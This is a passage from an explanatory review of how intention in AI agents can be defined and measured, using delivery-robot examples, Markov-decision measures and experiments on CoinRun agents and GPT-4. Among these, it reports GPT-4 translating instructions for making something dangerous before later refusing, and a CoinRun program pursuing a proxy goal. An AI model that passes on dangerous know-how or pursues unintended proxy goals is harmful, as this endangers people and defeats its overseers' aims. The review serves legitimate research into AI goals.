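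These results support the use of utilities but provide little evidence about the definition of intention. The agent doesn't intend to kill the man on the side track whether the lever saves one stranger, a brother or several people, so differences in intention cannot explain the differences in judgment. The contrast between the standard and loop versions is better evidence, because the intention changes while the number of deaths stays the same. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also asked people directly what they thought the agent intended and compared the answers with their model.

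### The chairman and the environment

The evidence that is hardest to reconcile with the causal definitions comes from an experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe. His participants read about a company chairman who hears that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. He starts the programme, and it harms the environment. In another version, Knobe changed only the word "harm" to "help".

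According to *Investigating conceptions of intentional action by analyzing participant generated scenarios*, most people said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but most did not think he helped it intentionally. They were also much more willing to blame him for the harm than to praise him for the help. Later researchers have found the same asymmetry many times. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review, reports it across different ages and stories, and *The Dual Process model* reports it in people with various personality traits.

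The chairman foresees the side effect equally clearly in both stories and is equally indifferent to it. Most people judge that he intends the harm but not the help. He intends neither under the guaranteed-outcome test and obliquely intends both under Ashton's definition, so each matches most people's judgment in only one story. Any definition that uses only the chairman's probabilities and utilities must treat the two stories alike, because these are the same in both. Courts avoid this problem in practice because people aren't prosecuted for beneficial side effects.

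A defender of the causal definitions could reply that Knobe asked whether the chairman acted *intentionally*, whereas they define the intention *with which* an agent acts. The two can differ, as the man who pumps poisoned water shows, but the asymmetry isn't limited to the word "intentionally". *Moral judgment as information processing* reports that people also more often say that the harming chairman *intended* the outcome than that the helping one did. They even more often say that the harming chairman *knew* about the outcome than that the helping one did, although both were told.

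Quillien and German's *A simple definition of 'intentionally'* proposes that people call an outcome intentional to the extent that it depended on the agent's attitude to it, which explains the chairman case better. To see how this could produce the asymmetry, suppose the profit is worth 10 to the chairman, and compare him with someone who values the profit equally but values the environment at 15. That person would reject the harmful programme, because 10 − 15 is negative, so the harm depended on the chairman's indifference. The same person would accept the helpful programme, as the chairman did, so the help did not depend on his attitude. The comparison has to be with a person of ordinary concern, because a chairman who hated the environment would have rejected the helpful programme.

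Ashton and Franklin report that Quillien and German's tests of the proposal gave good results. The proposal also gives the same verdict as the courts on the bomber, since anyone who cared normally about the passengers would have gone shopping instead. However, it does not obviously distinguish means from side effects. In both trolley cases, the agent would leave the lever alone only if he gave the man's death a weight of more than 49, about five times the weight of any other death. The death therefore depends on his attitude to the same degree whether or not the collision stops the trolley.

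Researchers still disagree about why people answer as they do. *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality* uses behavioural and neural evidence to argue that emotion leads people to call bad side effects intentional, while ideas about what is statistically normal lead them to deny that good ones are. *Cold Side-Effect Effect* argues that affect does not mediate the influence of moral considerations. If emotion is responsible, the answers about harm are easier to dismiss as a mistake. If people are applying something like Quillien and German's rule, they are consistently using a different concept from the one the causal definitions describe.

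### When to depart from ordinary usage

There are good reasons to define intention differently from how people use the word. If people call an outcome intentional partly because it is bad, then using their judgments of intention to decide how much blame an agent deserves would count the badness twice. Predicting the bomber's behaviour also requires knowing that he would take the money without the deaths if he could. The guaranteed-outcome test shows this, but oblique intent and most people's judgments would not.

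Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent has never simply described a person's mental state. Courts use it to allocate blame and manage risk, and they often infer or impute it for those purposes. On this view, a bomber's murder conviction doesn't show that he was trying to kill the passengers. A definition of intention can therefore imply that he wasn't trying to kill them without giving a reason not to convict him.

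A definition meant for use in court is more constrained. English judges generally decline to define intent and leave it to the jury's good sense, so verdicts probably reflect the asymmetry that Knobe found. Ashton also worries that computer scientists who invent their own concept of intent could change the law without democratic authority. The Model Penal Code avoids much of this conflict by using separate words for purpose and knowledge. A causal model can represent both. The guaranteed-outcome test identifies the bomber's purpose, and the repaired version of Ashton's conditions identifies what he knowingly caused in pursuing it.

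## Does intention come in degrees?

The evidence that an agent has an intention comes in degrees, and so do several other things connected with it, but there is little reason to think that the intention itself does. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition allows only a yes or a no. Other researchers have proposed numerical measures, which they describe as measures of intention, commitment or goal-directedness. For the delivery robot, such a number could describe any of the following:

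- how strongly the robot's behaviour supports the claim that it intends to deliver the parcel;
- how close its action comes to the best available one for delivering it;
- how many obstacles it would work around;
- how much of its reason for going out delivery supplies;
- how firmly it keeps to its plan once it is on the road.

The items on this list can differ a great deal for the same agent. The cautious robot from earlier sections, which cares more about not waking the neighbour, goes out only to deliver the parcel, yet it takes the road that gives it a lower chance of doing so. The number of rounds an agent passes in the Intentional Agency Experiment is a count of obstacles. Most of the newer measures concern the first two items on the list.

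### Scope of agency and the intention quotient

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, propose a measure to use after an accident, when someone has to decide whether an autonomous system caused the harm intentionally. They model the world as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A program then computes three probabilities of reaching the outcome from a given state: the highest that any allowed policy could produce (P_max), the lowest (P_min), and the one that the agent's own policy produces (P_agent). These give two numbers:

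scope of agency = P_max − P_min

intention quotient = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

The *scope of agency* is how much the agent could have changed the probability of the outcome. The *intention quotient* is 1 if the agent does as much as possible to bring the outcome about, and 0 if it does as much as possible to prevent it. For a sequence of states, such as the seconds before a collision, the method averages the scope of agency across states. It also averages the intention quotients, weighting each by its state's scope, so that moments when the agent had little influence over the outcome have little effect on the overall quotient.

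Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), treats the quotient as the amount of evidence for an intention and the scope as the confidence the evidence deserves. The method finds evidence of intentional behaviour if the scope reaches one threshold and the quotient reaches another. If the scope is large enough but the quotient is below a third, lower threshold, it finds evidence of non-intentional behaviour. Any other result is inconclusive.

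Sunshine is not a problem for the method, because the robot's scope of agency over the weather is zero. The method therefore yields no finding about sunshine, however much the robot would like a sunny day.

When the result is inconclusive, the method adds counterfactual scenarios. An expert can suggest them by asking, for example, what the car would have done if the pedestrian had been visible earlier. A program can also generate them by changing the background conditions while keeping the same sequence of positions and speeds, as long as that sequence remains possible and still ends in the outcome. The method then recalculates both numbers over all the scenarios and repeats the process until it reaches a conclusion or a preset limit.

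### Three drivers and a pedestrian

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tried the method on a simulated collision. A car driving along a slippery road towards a crossing hits a pedestrian who was hidden by a parked truck. At each step the car can brake, accelerate or coast, and the model has about 120,000 states. They set the threshold for the scope of agency at 0.5 and the thresholds for the quotient at 0.25 and 0.75. To keep the comparison realistic, they excluded policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres.

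Cano Córdoba had programmed the driver to reach the end of the street and to hit the pedestrian if it got the chance. In the original sequence the driver's quotient was 0.73, but its scope of agency was only 0.18, because even the best driver could not have done much to change the outcome on that road. The program therefore generated further scenarios in batches of five, varying where the road was slippery and by how much, how cautious the pedestrian was, and whether the truck blocked the view. After four batches the average quotient was 0.84 and the average scope was 0.50, which was enough to classify the behaviour as intentional.

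The researchers then compared three drivers in the same situation:

| Driver | Scenarios examined | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to hit the pedestrian | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | intentional |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | none |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | non-intentional |

The extra scenarios clearly help. In the original sequence, all three drivers had so little influence that their behaviour revealed almost nothing, but a single scenario with better visibility and a drier road could distinguish them. However, Cano Córdoba wrote the drivers and the accident by hand, and he says that the match between the method's findings and the drivers' design only illustrates the method. A proper validation would compare the findings with people's judgments.

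The study's three drivers also don't include the kind that would test the method hardest, one who isn't aiming for a collision but whose aim is best served by the behaviour most likely to cause one.

### Full marks for waking the neighbour

The delivery robot is such an agent. Staying at home would rule out both delivering the parcel and waking the neighbour, and taking the main road makes each as likely as possible. The robot's scope of agency is therefore 0.9 for delivery and 0.8 for waking the neighbour, and its quotient is 1 for both. By the traffic study's thresholds, this is strong evidence that the robot intends each outcome. The method would stop there, because it generates counterfactual scenarios only when the first result is inconclusive.

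Further scenarios could separate the two outcomes. Suppose the roads swapped their noise levels, so that the main road woke the neighbour with probability 0.1 and the side road with probability 0.8. The robot would still take the main road. Its quotient for delivery would stay at 1, but its quotient for waking the neighbour would fall to 0.125, and the average over the actual and imagined cases would be about 0.56. So the method would work better if it always included other scenarios, especially ones in which different actions make each outcome most likely.

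Changing the list of allowed policies can reverse the result. Someone might exclude staying at home as unrealistic for a delivery robot, much as the researchers excluded cars that stop for no reason. P_min for delivery would then be 0.6, from the side road, and the scope of agency would be 0.3, which is too low for a finding of intention. The scope for waking the neighbour would be 0.7, and the quotient would still be 1. The first finding would then be that the robot intends to wake the neighbour, with no conclusion yet about whether it intends to deliver the parcel.

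Middling scores are also hard to interpret. The cautious robot on the side road has a quotient of 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, for delivery. A robot that chose at random among its three options would deliver half the time and score about 0.56, close to the score of the driver that ignored the pedestrian. Yet the random robot has no aim, while the cautious robot is trying to deliver the parcel. Cano Córdoba lists three reasons why an agent with an intention may fall short of the maximum: it was imperfectly trained, it is trading one goal off against others, or it learned in a slightly different environment. These are good reasons not to demand a perfect score, but they also show that a lower quotient need not mean a weaker intention. The cautious robot, for example, falls short only because it also cares about the neighbour.

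Cano Córdoba and colleagues suggested that the quotient could also measure commitment. Under the thesis's own definition, an agent is committed to an outcome if, from some point in the sequence onwards, the quotient stays above a threshold for as long as the outcome is neither nearly impossible nor nearly certain. This sensibly allows an agent to give up on a hopeless goal. But the definition also allows the starting point to be the last state of the sequence. If the sequence ends in a collision, the collision is certain by then and the requirement no longer applies, so even the cautious driver would count as committed to hitting the pedestrian. The definition needs a limit on how late the commitment can begin.

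### Degrees of blame

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use almost the same arithmetic to grade blame. To find how blameworthy action a is for a bad outcome G, compared with an alternative a′, they take

P(G | do(a)) − P(G | do(a′)),

or 0 if this is negative. They then reduce it if a′ would have been costlier for the agent, by multiplying it by (N − extra cost)/N. N is a number larger than the cost of any action, and a larger N makes costs matter less. The *degree of blameworthiness* of a is the highest result for any alternative.

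In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, six people will die unless the agent pulls a lever. Pulling it cannot save five of them, but it lowers the sixth person's chance of dying to 0.2. If the costs are equal, an agent who leaves the lever alone has a degree of blameworthiness of 0.8 for the sixth death and 0 for each of the others. In another example, Bob could save Tom only by giving up his own life. If we put that cost at 90, Bob's blameworthiness for Tom's death is 0.1 with N = 100 but 0.91 with N = 1,000. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the choice of N is somewhat subjective. They also allow the calculation to use the probabilities that the agent *should* have had, so a drunk driver's certainty that he would get home safely doesn't excuse him.

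If we ignore costs, the robot on the main road has a degree of blameworthiness of 0.8 for waking the neighbour, because staying at home would not have woken her. Multiplying its scope of agency by its intention quotient also gives 0.8. The two calculations always agree if they use the same alternatives and probabilities, because both equal P_agent − P_min. Cano Córdoba and colleagues divide that difference by the scope of agency and treat the result as evidence of intention, whereas Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat the difference itself as a measure of blame and test for intention separately.

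Keeping blame and intention separate is an advantage, because either can occur without the other. The robot is to blame for waking the neighbour without intending it. Conversely, in a version of a story by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Jones poisons Smith, but if he had not, a man called Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith instead. If Jones was certain of this, his blameworthiness for the death is 0, since Smith would have died either way, yet Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner hold that he intended to kill him. Their definition gives this result if Jones would rather poison Smith than shoot him, because he would then have a reason to use the poison unless it were certain both that Smith would die and that Jones would not have to shoot him.

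However, they set the degree of praise at 0 for any outcome the agent did not intend. This is consistent with how Knobe's participants were reluctant to praise the chairman for helping the environment.

### Goal-directedness as predictability

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us to predict it. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, compares two predictions of an agent's choices, one that assumes a particular utility function and one that is a blind guess. The calculation has three steps:

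1. For each level of expected utility that the agent could reach, find the most random policy that reaches it. This gives a range of models, from an agent that pursues the goal perfectly to one that is hopeless at it.
2. Choose the model that best predicts what the agent does, measured by the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the agent's choices.
3. Subtract the score of a model that gives every action the same probability.

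When there is a single decision, the models in step 1 give each action a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where a larger β describes a more competent agent. In the paper's example, a mouse can see whether cheese is to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model predicts "towards the cheese" with probability 0.8 and has an average score of −0.50, while a blind guess scores −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would have a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

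MacDermott and colleagues prove that doubling every utility does not change the measure, and that an agent always scores 0 for a utility function that its decisions cannot affect. The measure also allows for imperfect competence, since the mouse that sometimes errs still scores above 0.

The delivery robot nevertheless gets the top score for both of its outcomes, which with three options is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. The main road is the single best action for delivering the parcel and also for waking the neighbour, so a model of a perfect agent with either goal predicts the robot's choice with certainty. The robot even gets 1.10 for letting the neighbour sleep, because the measure counts the worst possible pursuit of a goal as being as informative as the best. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could make the score negative in such cases.

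The cautious robot scores only 0.04 on delivery. It always takes the side road, which is neither the best option for delivering nor the worst, so no model of an agent that cares only about delivery predicts this well. The best such model gives the side road a probability of about 0.35, barely more than the 0.33 of a blind guess. Under its actual utility function, which includes both the parcel and the neighbour, the robot scores the full 1.10. The measure therefore works well for testing whether an agent is pursuing a whole set of priorities, but a low score for one outcome does not show that the agent lacks an intention to bring it about.

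A higher score also doesn't mean a stronger intention. MacDermott and colleagues interpret their measure as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one, and note that a larger decision problem allows for more evidence. Adding six useless roads to the robot's map could double its score for taking the main road, to 2.20, without strengthening its intention to deliver the parcel.

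### Probability as a measure

Some proposals treat the degree of intention as the probability that the agent will bring the outcome about. *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (Werner, 2025) defines a *probabilistic intention* this way, so that an agent plans an outcome with probability p if its strategy makes the outcome happen with probability p. Werner says his basic notion of planning is neutral about what the agent believes or desires. Under this definition, the robot on the main road plans delivery with probability 0.9 and waking the neighbour with probability 0.8.

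Werner's *utilitarian intention* is closer to a measure of persistence. An agent has this intention with threshold u if its strategy brings about the outcome in every future where doing so is worth at least u to the agent. The agent can therefore abandon the plan when it meets an unexpected difficulty or a tempting alternative. A lower u describes an agent that will put up with more, so the threshold is a good way to represent the difference between a half-hearted resolution and a stubborn one.

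In *Policy Graphs and Intention*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025) estimate probabilities by watching an agent. They sort its situations into a limited number of states, count how often it takes each action in each state and where the action leads, and draw the result as a network called a *policy graph*. A human observer then proposes "desires", each consisting of an action and the states in which it would be desirable. The agent's intention to fulfil a desire is the probability that it will do so from its current state. The observer ignores any intention below a *commitment threshold*. Lowering the threshold lets the observer explain more of the agent's behaviour but makes the explanations less reliable.

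The test used pairs of agents playing *Overcooked-AI*, a simulated kitchen in which two cooks make and serve onion soup. In one state, a cook holding a dish stands by a pot of finished soup. The probability that it serves the soup is 0.505, because its partner may also be fetching a dish and the first cook often lets the partner serve instead. With a threshold of 0.5, the first cook intends to serve the soup.

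This number is useful to anyone who works with the cook, but it combines what the cook is trying to do with how likely it is to succeed. In another kitchen, one cook spent 80% of its time waiting for its partner to pass it onions, and Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues conclude that there can be no intentional behaviour while the means are missing. That seems too strong, since people who are waiting for ingredients usually still intend to cook. Similarly, if traffic lowered the delivery robot's chance of delivery on the main road to 0.4 and the side road were closed, the robot would still set out to deliver the parcel, but with a threshold of 0.5 it would not count as intending to.

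The robot's side effect also passes this threshold if an observer proposes it as a desire. People normally wouldn't propose it, so separating aims from side effects depends heavily on their own understanding of the robot.

### How much of the reason?

None of these measures describes how much of an agent's reason for acting comes from a given outcome, but the guaranteed-outcome test suggests one that would. We can take how much guaranteeing the outcome would raise an alternative's value, and divide it by the action's advantage over that alternative without the guarantee. For the robot, going out by the main road is worth 8.2 more than staying, and guaranteeing delivery raises the value of staying by 9, so delivery supplies 110% of the reason. Guaranteeing that the neighbour wakes *lowers* the value of staying by 0.8, so waking her supplies −10%.

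| | Ordinary robot: delivery | Ordinary robot: waking the neighbour | Cautious robot: delivery | Cautious robot: waking the neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the outcome | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Intention quotient | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Goal-directedness (at most 1.10) | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Share of the reason for going out | 110% | −10% | 109% | −9% |

Only the last row clearly separates what each robot is trying to do from what it merely causes. It is also the only row that requires knowing the robot's utilities, which may be unknown after a real accident.

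### Partial intentions

The philosopher Richard Holton argues that intentions themselves can be partial. He considers people who are unsure which of several plans will achieve an end, so they pursue more than one or keep others in reserve. He calls an intention partial when it is one of several that aim at the same end. Partial intention resembles partial belief, in which someone spreads their confidence over several possibilities instead of settling on one.

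Suppose a customer is equally likely to be at home or at her office, and the robot sends a copy of an urgent document to each address. Getting the document to her is worth 10 and each copy costs 1 to send, so sending both has an expected value of 8, while sending only one has an expected value of 4. The robot has done more than wish that the document would reach her at home, since it has sent a copy there. But it has not settled on reaching her at home, and it would be odd for it to plan the rest of its day on the assumption that it will. We can call this intermediate state partial intention. The case resembles Michael Bratman's example of a person playing two video games at once, only one of which can be won.

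Someone who thinks that intending is all or nothing can describe the same case differently. The robot fully intends both to send a copy to each address and that the customer get the document at one of them, but its confidence about where she is is divided. This description seems to leave nothing out, and it explains why the robot sends each copy as carefully as it would send a single one.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition also doesn't need partial intentions here, but its result is harder to accept. If the document were certain to reach the customer whenever she was at home, sending nothing would be worth 5, which is less than 8. The same is true for the office. If both were guaranteed, sending nothing would be worth 10. The two outcomes therefore form a minimal set, so the robot intends to reach her at home and intends to reach her at the office, although it knows it can't do both.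 Anyone who thinks a rational agent's intentions must be jointly achievable has a reason to prefer Holton's description, or to say that the robot intends only that she get the document.

Even if Holton is right, partial intentions do not provide a scale. Degrees of belief can have numbers because they correspond to probabilities, which add up to 1 over the possibilities. But an intention is partial because its plan has others alongside it, and nothing in the example makes the intention to reach the customer at home a half rather than a third. If she were 90% likely to be at home, the robot would be more *confident* of reaching her there, but saying that it also intended this more seems to add little.

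The same applies to the strength of desire. A robot that values delivery at 1,000 will pay higher tolls and try more roads than one that values it at 10. But on an ordinary morning, both take the main road in order to deliver a parcel. Their utilities already explain why one would persist longer, so a separate degree of intention would add nothing to the explanation.

### Where to draw the line

A threshold can turn any graded measure into a yes or a no, but someone has to choose the threshold. Cano Córdoba describes those in the traffic study as "reasonable arbitrary choices". With an upper threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.75, the driver that ignores the pedestrian would count as showing evidence of intending to hit them. The cook in *Overcooked-AI* intends to serve soup if the commitment threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.51.

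Cano Córdoba defends adjustable thresholds by comparing them to standards of proof, which are stricter in criminal courts than in civil ones. This is a good defence of using a threshold for evidence, because a court has to decide at some point and can fix the standard before it knows whom the result will favour. But an intention quotient of 0.75 does not mean that the agent has a 75% chance of having the intention. To calculate that chance, a court would need to know how common the intention is and how often agents with and without it behave this way.

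MacDermott and colleagues' measure comes closer to what a court would need, because it compares how well two hypotheses predict the behaviour. A score of 1.10 means that the robot's choice was three times as probable under the goal-directed model as under a blind guess. But the rival hypothesis is pure chance, whereas a lawyer defending the robot would say that it was delivering a parcel. The robot would be equally likely to take the main road whether it wanted to deliver the parcel or wake the neighbour, so its choice is no evidence for one goal over the other, whatever threshold is used.

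A cut-off on the share of the reason would not reproduce the guaranteed-outcome test either. The donor in the earlier example values helping people at 10 and a free tote bag at 1. If giving costs her 3, the bag supplies 12.5% of her reason (1/8), and she does not intend to get it. If giving costs her only 0.5, the bag supplies about 9.5% (1/10.5), and she does intend to get it. Any cut-off low enough to count the bag as intended in the second case would also count it as intended in the first.

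In her case, the threshold is the point where giving costs exactly what the bag is worth to her. As with any threshold, a tiny change in the cost around that point changes the verdict, but here it also changes what she would do if the help were guaranteed.

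## Can an agent's intentions be inferred from its behaviour?

An observer can infer an agent's intentions from its behaviour, but only by assuming something about how the agent's goals lead to its actions. Ward and colleagues formalise one such assumption, that the agent responds optimally to every change in its circumstances. They define *behavioural* intention, which an observer can test for without knowing the agent's utilities, and prove that it coincides with subjective intention under this assumption.

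### Watching for a change of policy

The behavioural definition replaces the subjective definition's comparison of utilities with something an observer can see, namely whether the agent changes its policy when certain outcomes are guaranteed. Ward and colleagues represent the agent as a *policy oracle*, a function Γ that takes a causal model and returns the policy the agent would adopt in it. If M is the model of the agent's actual situation, a list of guarantees passes the test when

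Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with every outcome on the list held as it would be under Γ(M)).

The agent behaviourally intends an outcome in a setting if some minimal list with this effect contains that outcome in that setting. M represents the world as it is, not as the agent believes it to be, and need not contain utilities. As in the Intentional Agency Experiment, the agent must know about the change before it chooses, but here the tester supplies the outcome instead of preventing it.

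| What the tester guarantees | Main road | Side road | Stay | The robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2 | 5.9 | 0 | Main road |
| Delivery in settings 7–8 | 8.2 | 7.9 | 2 | Main road |
| Delivery in settings 7–9 | 8.2 | 8.9 | 3 | Side road |
| Waking the neighbour in settings 1–8 | 8.2 | 5.2 | −0.8 | Main road |
| Delivery in settings 1–9, side road closed | 8.2 | – | 9 | Stay |

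We use the utilities in the table only to predict what the delivery robot will do. A tester who sees only the last column can still conclude that the robot intends to deliver the parcel and does not intend to wake the neighbour.

While the side road is open, however, the robot behaviourally intends delivery only in settings 7–9. The subjective definition lets us ignore the side road and compare the main road with staying, but a tester can't do this, because the robot responds to every option it has. The tester has to close the side road and repeat the test to discover that delivery in settings 1–6 is also part of why the robot went out.

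### The equivalence theorem

Ward and colleagues prove that behavioural and subjective intention agree under two assumptions:

1. The agent is *robustly optimal*, meaning that its policy maximises expected utility under every intervention.
2. The agent adopts its policy π instead of an alternative π′ only if π has strictly higher expected utility.

Their proof compares π and π′ once the guarantees are in place.

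- The guarantees give each outcome the value it would have under π anyway, so they don't change what π is worth.
- Suppose the agent switches from π to π′. Because it is optimal, π′ must now be worth at least as much as π. That is exactly the inequality in the subjective definition.
- Suppose instead that the inequality holds. If π′ is now worth more than π, an optimal agent cannot stay with π. If the two are worth the same, optimality allows either, and the second assumption makes the agent switch.

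The same lists of guarantees therefore pass both tests, and so the minimal lists are the same too.

The second assumption matters most for agents with only one goal. Suppose a robot cares only about delivery and loses nothing by driving, so that the main road is worth 9. With the side road closed and delivery guaranteed in settings 1–9, staying is also worth 9. A robot that kept driving would still be optimal, but the tester would see no change in its behaviour and wrongly conclude that it didn't intend delivery.

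We can't apply the assumption to every pair of policies, because an agent facing a tie would violate it whichever policy it chose. In the proof, π′ is a baseline policy, such as staying at home, which the agent gives up only if it gains by switching.

The theorem also requires the reference set in the subjective definition to contain whatever policy the agent would switch to, a condition that Ward and colleagues do not state. If the set contains only the policy of staying, the two definitions give different results for the robot as long as the side road is open.

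Robust optimality is a strong assumption about beliefs as well as choices, because an agent that picks the best policy under every intervention must in effect know how the world works. Ward and colleagues cite a result by Richens and Everitt that an observer could recover the correct causal model from such an agent's behaviour. The theorem does not cover the robot with the old map, which is not robustly optimal, even though that robot too would stay at home if it knew the parcel would arrive regardless.

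### Adaptation as the mark of an agent

The behavioural definition builds on the idea in *Discovering Agents* that an agent would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would set another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock might happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

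The paper's main example is a mouse on ice, standing in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3, so it goes right. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse can learn this, the mouse goes left. The mouse also goes left if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose.

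An experimenter can also find out which of these things the mouse values for its own sake. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, which shows that it valued its position only as a means to the cheese. *Discovering Agents* turns this test into an algorithm that varies one part of a system at a time to identify the decision and utility variables. The paper proves that the algorithm is correct under five assumptions, one of which is that agents choose optimally after every such change.

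The changes have to be large enough to alter the agent's best choice. If the probability that the cheese is on the right fell only to 0.6, going right would still succeed more often (0.55 against 0.45), so a mouse that cared only about cheese would keep going right. The paper also breaks ties differently, by giving each agent a fixed order of preference among equally good policies. This prevents the agent from switching policies for no reason, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will drop a policy once its reason for it has gone. For example, the single-minded robot could rank the main road first and keep driving along it.

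According to *Discovering Agents*, a thermostat alone is not an agent, because if someone replaced its heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on in the cold. The thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Similarly, a trained game-playing program usually can't adapt to a change in what its actions do, but retraining would produce a different program. The paper therefore treats the training process as the agent, and generally not the finished program.

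The guaranteed-outcome test is easier for a thermostat to pass. If a fire keeps the room warm, the thermostat leaves the heater off. A tester who counts this as a change of policy will conclude that the thermostat intends the room to be warm. Strictly, its policy has not changed, because it still follows the same rule from temperature to action. But a finished game-playing program also follows a fixed rule from observations to actions, so a tester using the strict reading could never find that such a program intends anything.

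### A coin and a banana

Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural definition to two programs that other researchers had trained to play *CoinRun*, a video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and has to collect a coin while avoiding obstacles. During the first program's training, the coin was always at the right end. When di Langosco and colleagues put the coin directly in front of it, the program still carried on to the end of the level. The second program had trained with coins in many places. It went for the coin wherever it was, and no longer headed for the end when the coin was in front of it. Ward and colleagues conclude that the second program intended to get the coin and the first did not.

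They acknowledge that the first conclusion is premature. The definition requires checking lists of several outcomes, which they consider infeasible here, so the experiment shows only that the coin alone was not a sufficient reason. Moving the coin also differs slightly from guaranteeing that the program gets it, since the program still has to pick it up. The second program's response is closer to that of the mouse when someone moves the cheese. It is still good evidence that the coin guides the program's route, and the contrast between the two programs is striking because both would have appeared to pursue coins equally in the original levels.

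Their other subject was GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They instructed it to get a user to say "banana" once, and the user asked what to have for breakfast. GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user's question already mentioned a banana, it agreed that a banana was a good choice. When the question mentioned an apple instead, it still hinted at a tropical fruit that monkeys love. The definition requires this difference if GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

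In a variation, the instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first tried to get the user to say "monkey" and, once the user had, tried to get them to say "banana". Ward and colleagues count getting the user to say "monkey" as an intended means.

Ward and colleagues also tested a goal that was not in the instructions. A user who feared they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call the emergency services and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to get medical help.

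These are individual exchanges rather than frequencies over many trials, and Ward and colleagues note that small differences in wording can affect a language model's answers. They count a change only if the meaning of the answer changes, which is sensible but requires judgment. They also argue that GPT-4 adapts well enough to varied tasks to be approximately robustly optimal, and that the theorem therefore approximately applies.

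That last step is risky because a small departure from optimality can remove all the evidence. Suppose the delivery robot ignores differences in expected utility smaller than 1. It still takes the main road, which beats the side road by 2.3. Guaranteeing delivery raises the expected utility of the side road to at most 8.9 and that of staying to at most 9, so neither option becomes more than 0.8 better than the main road. The robot therefore never changes its policy, and the tester finds no intention to deliver, although delivery is the robot's only reason for going out.

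### An ambiguous translation

In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, a user asked GPT-4 to translate a French text containing instructions for making something dangerous, and GPT-4 translated it. When the user added a sentence naming the substance and saying they already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Supplying the outcome of the user knowing how to make the substance changed GPT-4's behaviour, so the definition, applied naively, implies that GPT-4 had translated the text to give the user this knowledge.

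Ward and colleagues offer two readings of GPT-4's behaviour. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the substance. If so, it resembles Louis, who ran over a pedestrian without knowing that the man was his uncle, and it did not intend to pass on the knowledge. Or GPT-4 may have understood the text all along, and naming the substance made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In that case, they say, teaching the user may have been intentional.

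On either reading, the added sentence changed what GPT-4 believed or what it was trying to do, as well as guaranteeing an outcome. But the theorem compares two situations in which the agent's utilities are the same. So although the second reading allows the teaching to be intentional, the refusal is not evidence that it was. GPT-4 might have foreseen that the user would learn something dangerous but cared only about producing a good translation.

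A better experiment would separate the two parts of the sentence. One version of the request could name the substance without saying the user knows how to make it. Another could say the user already knows everything in the text, without naming the substance. If GPT-4 refuses the first request and accepts the second, the name caused the refusal and the statement about the user's knowledge had no effect. The heart-attack example needs similar controls, because a user who has called an ambulance has also shown that they are taking the symptoms seriously.

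### Persistence in newer systems

Gervais and Nay report two experiments on more recent AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps without further instructions. In fifty trials, an agent had to build a working web server that checked users' identities. The experimenters introduced up to four kinds of failure: missing software, refused permissions, a network port already in use, and configuration files that became corrupted partway through. They randomized the order and severity of these failures.

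The agent never replaced its goal with a different one, even in trials where it gave up. When a command failed, it usually tried another approach and hardly ever just repeated the command. It finished most often when all four problems occurred together, apparently because small repairs were hopeless and it started again with a new design or even another programming language. In some trials counted as failures, it had written a complete server that the sabotaged environment wouldn't run.

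This matters to Gervais and Nay because courts infer purpose from persistence and from adapting to obstacles. The experiment resembles the later rounds of the Intentional Agency Experiment, in which the tester blocks one route after another. It supports the claim that the agent was trying to build the server, but the agent's instructions also asked for the server, so the experiment is weak evidence about aims that nobody assigned. Zero changes of goal in fifty independent trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, at the 95% confidence level.

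The experimenters could add a guaranteed-outcome test by putting a working server in place halfway through and telling the agent about it. The agent would stop if it was writing code in order to have a server, but carry on if it wanted something else, such as a finished program of its own.

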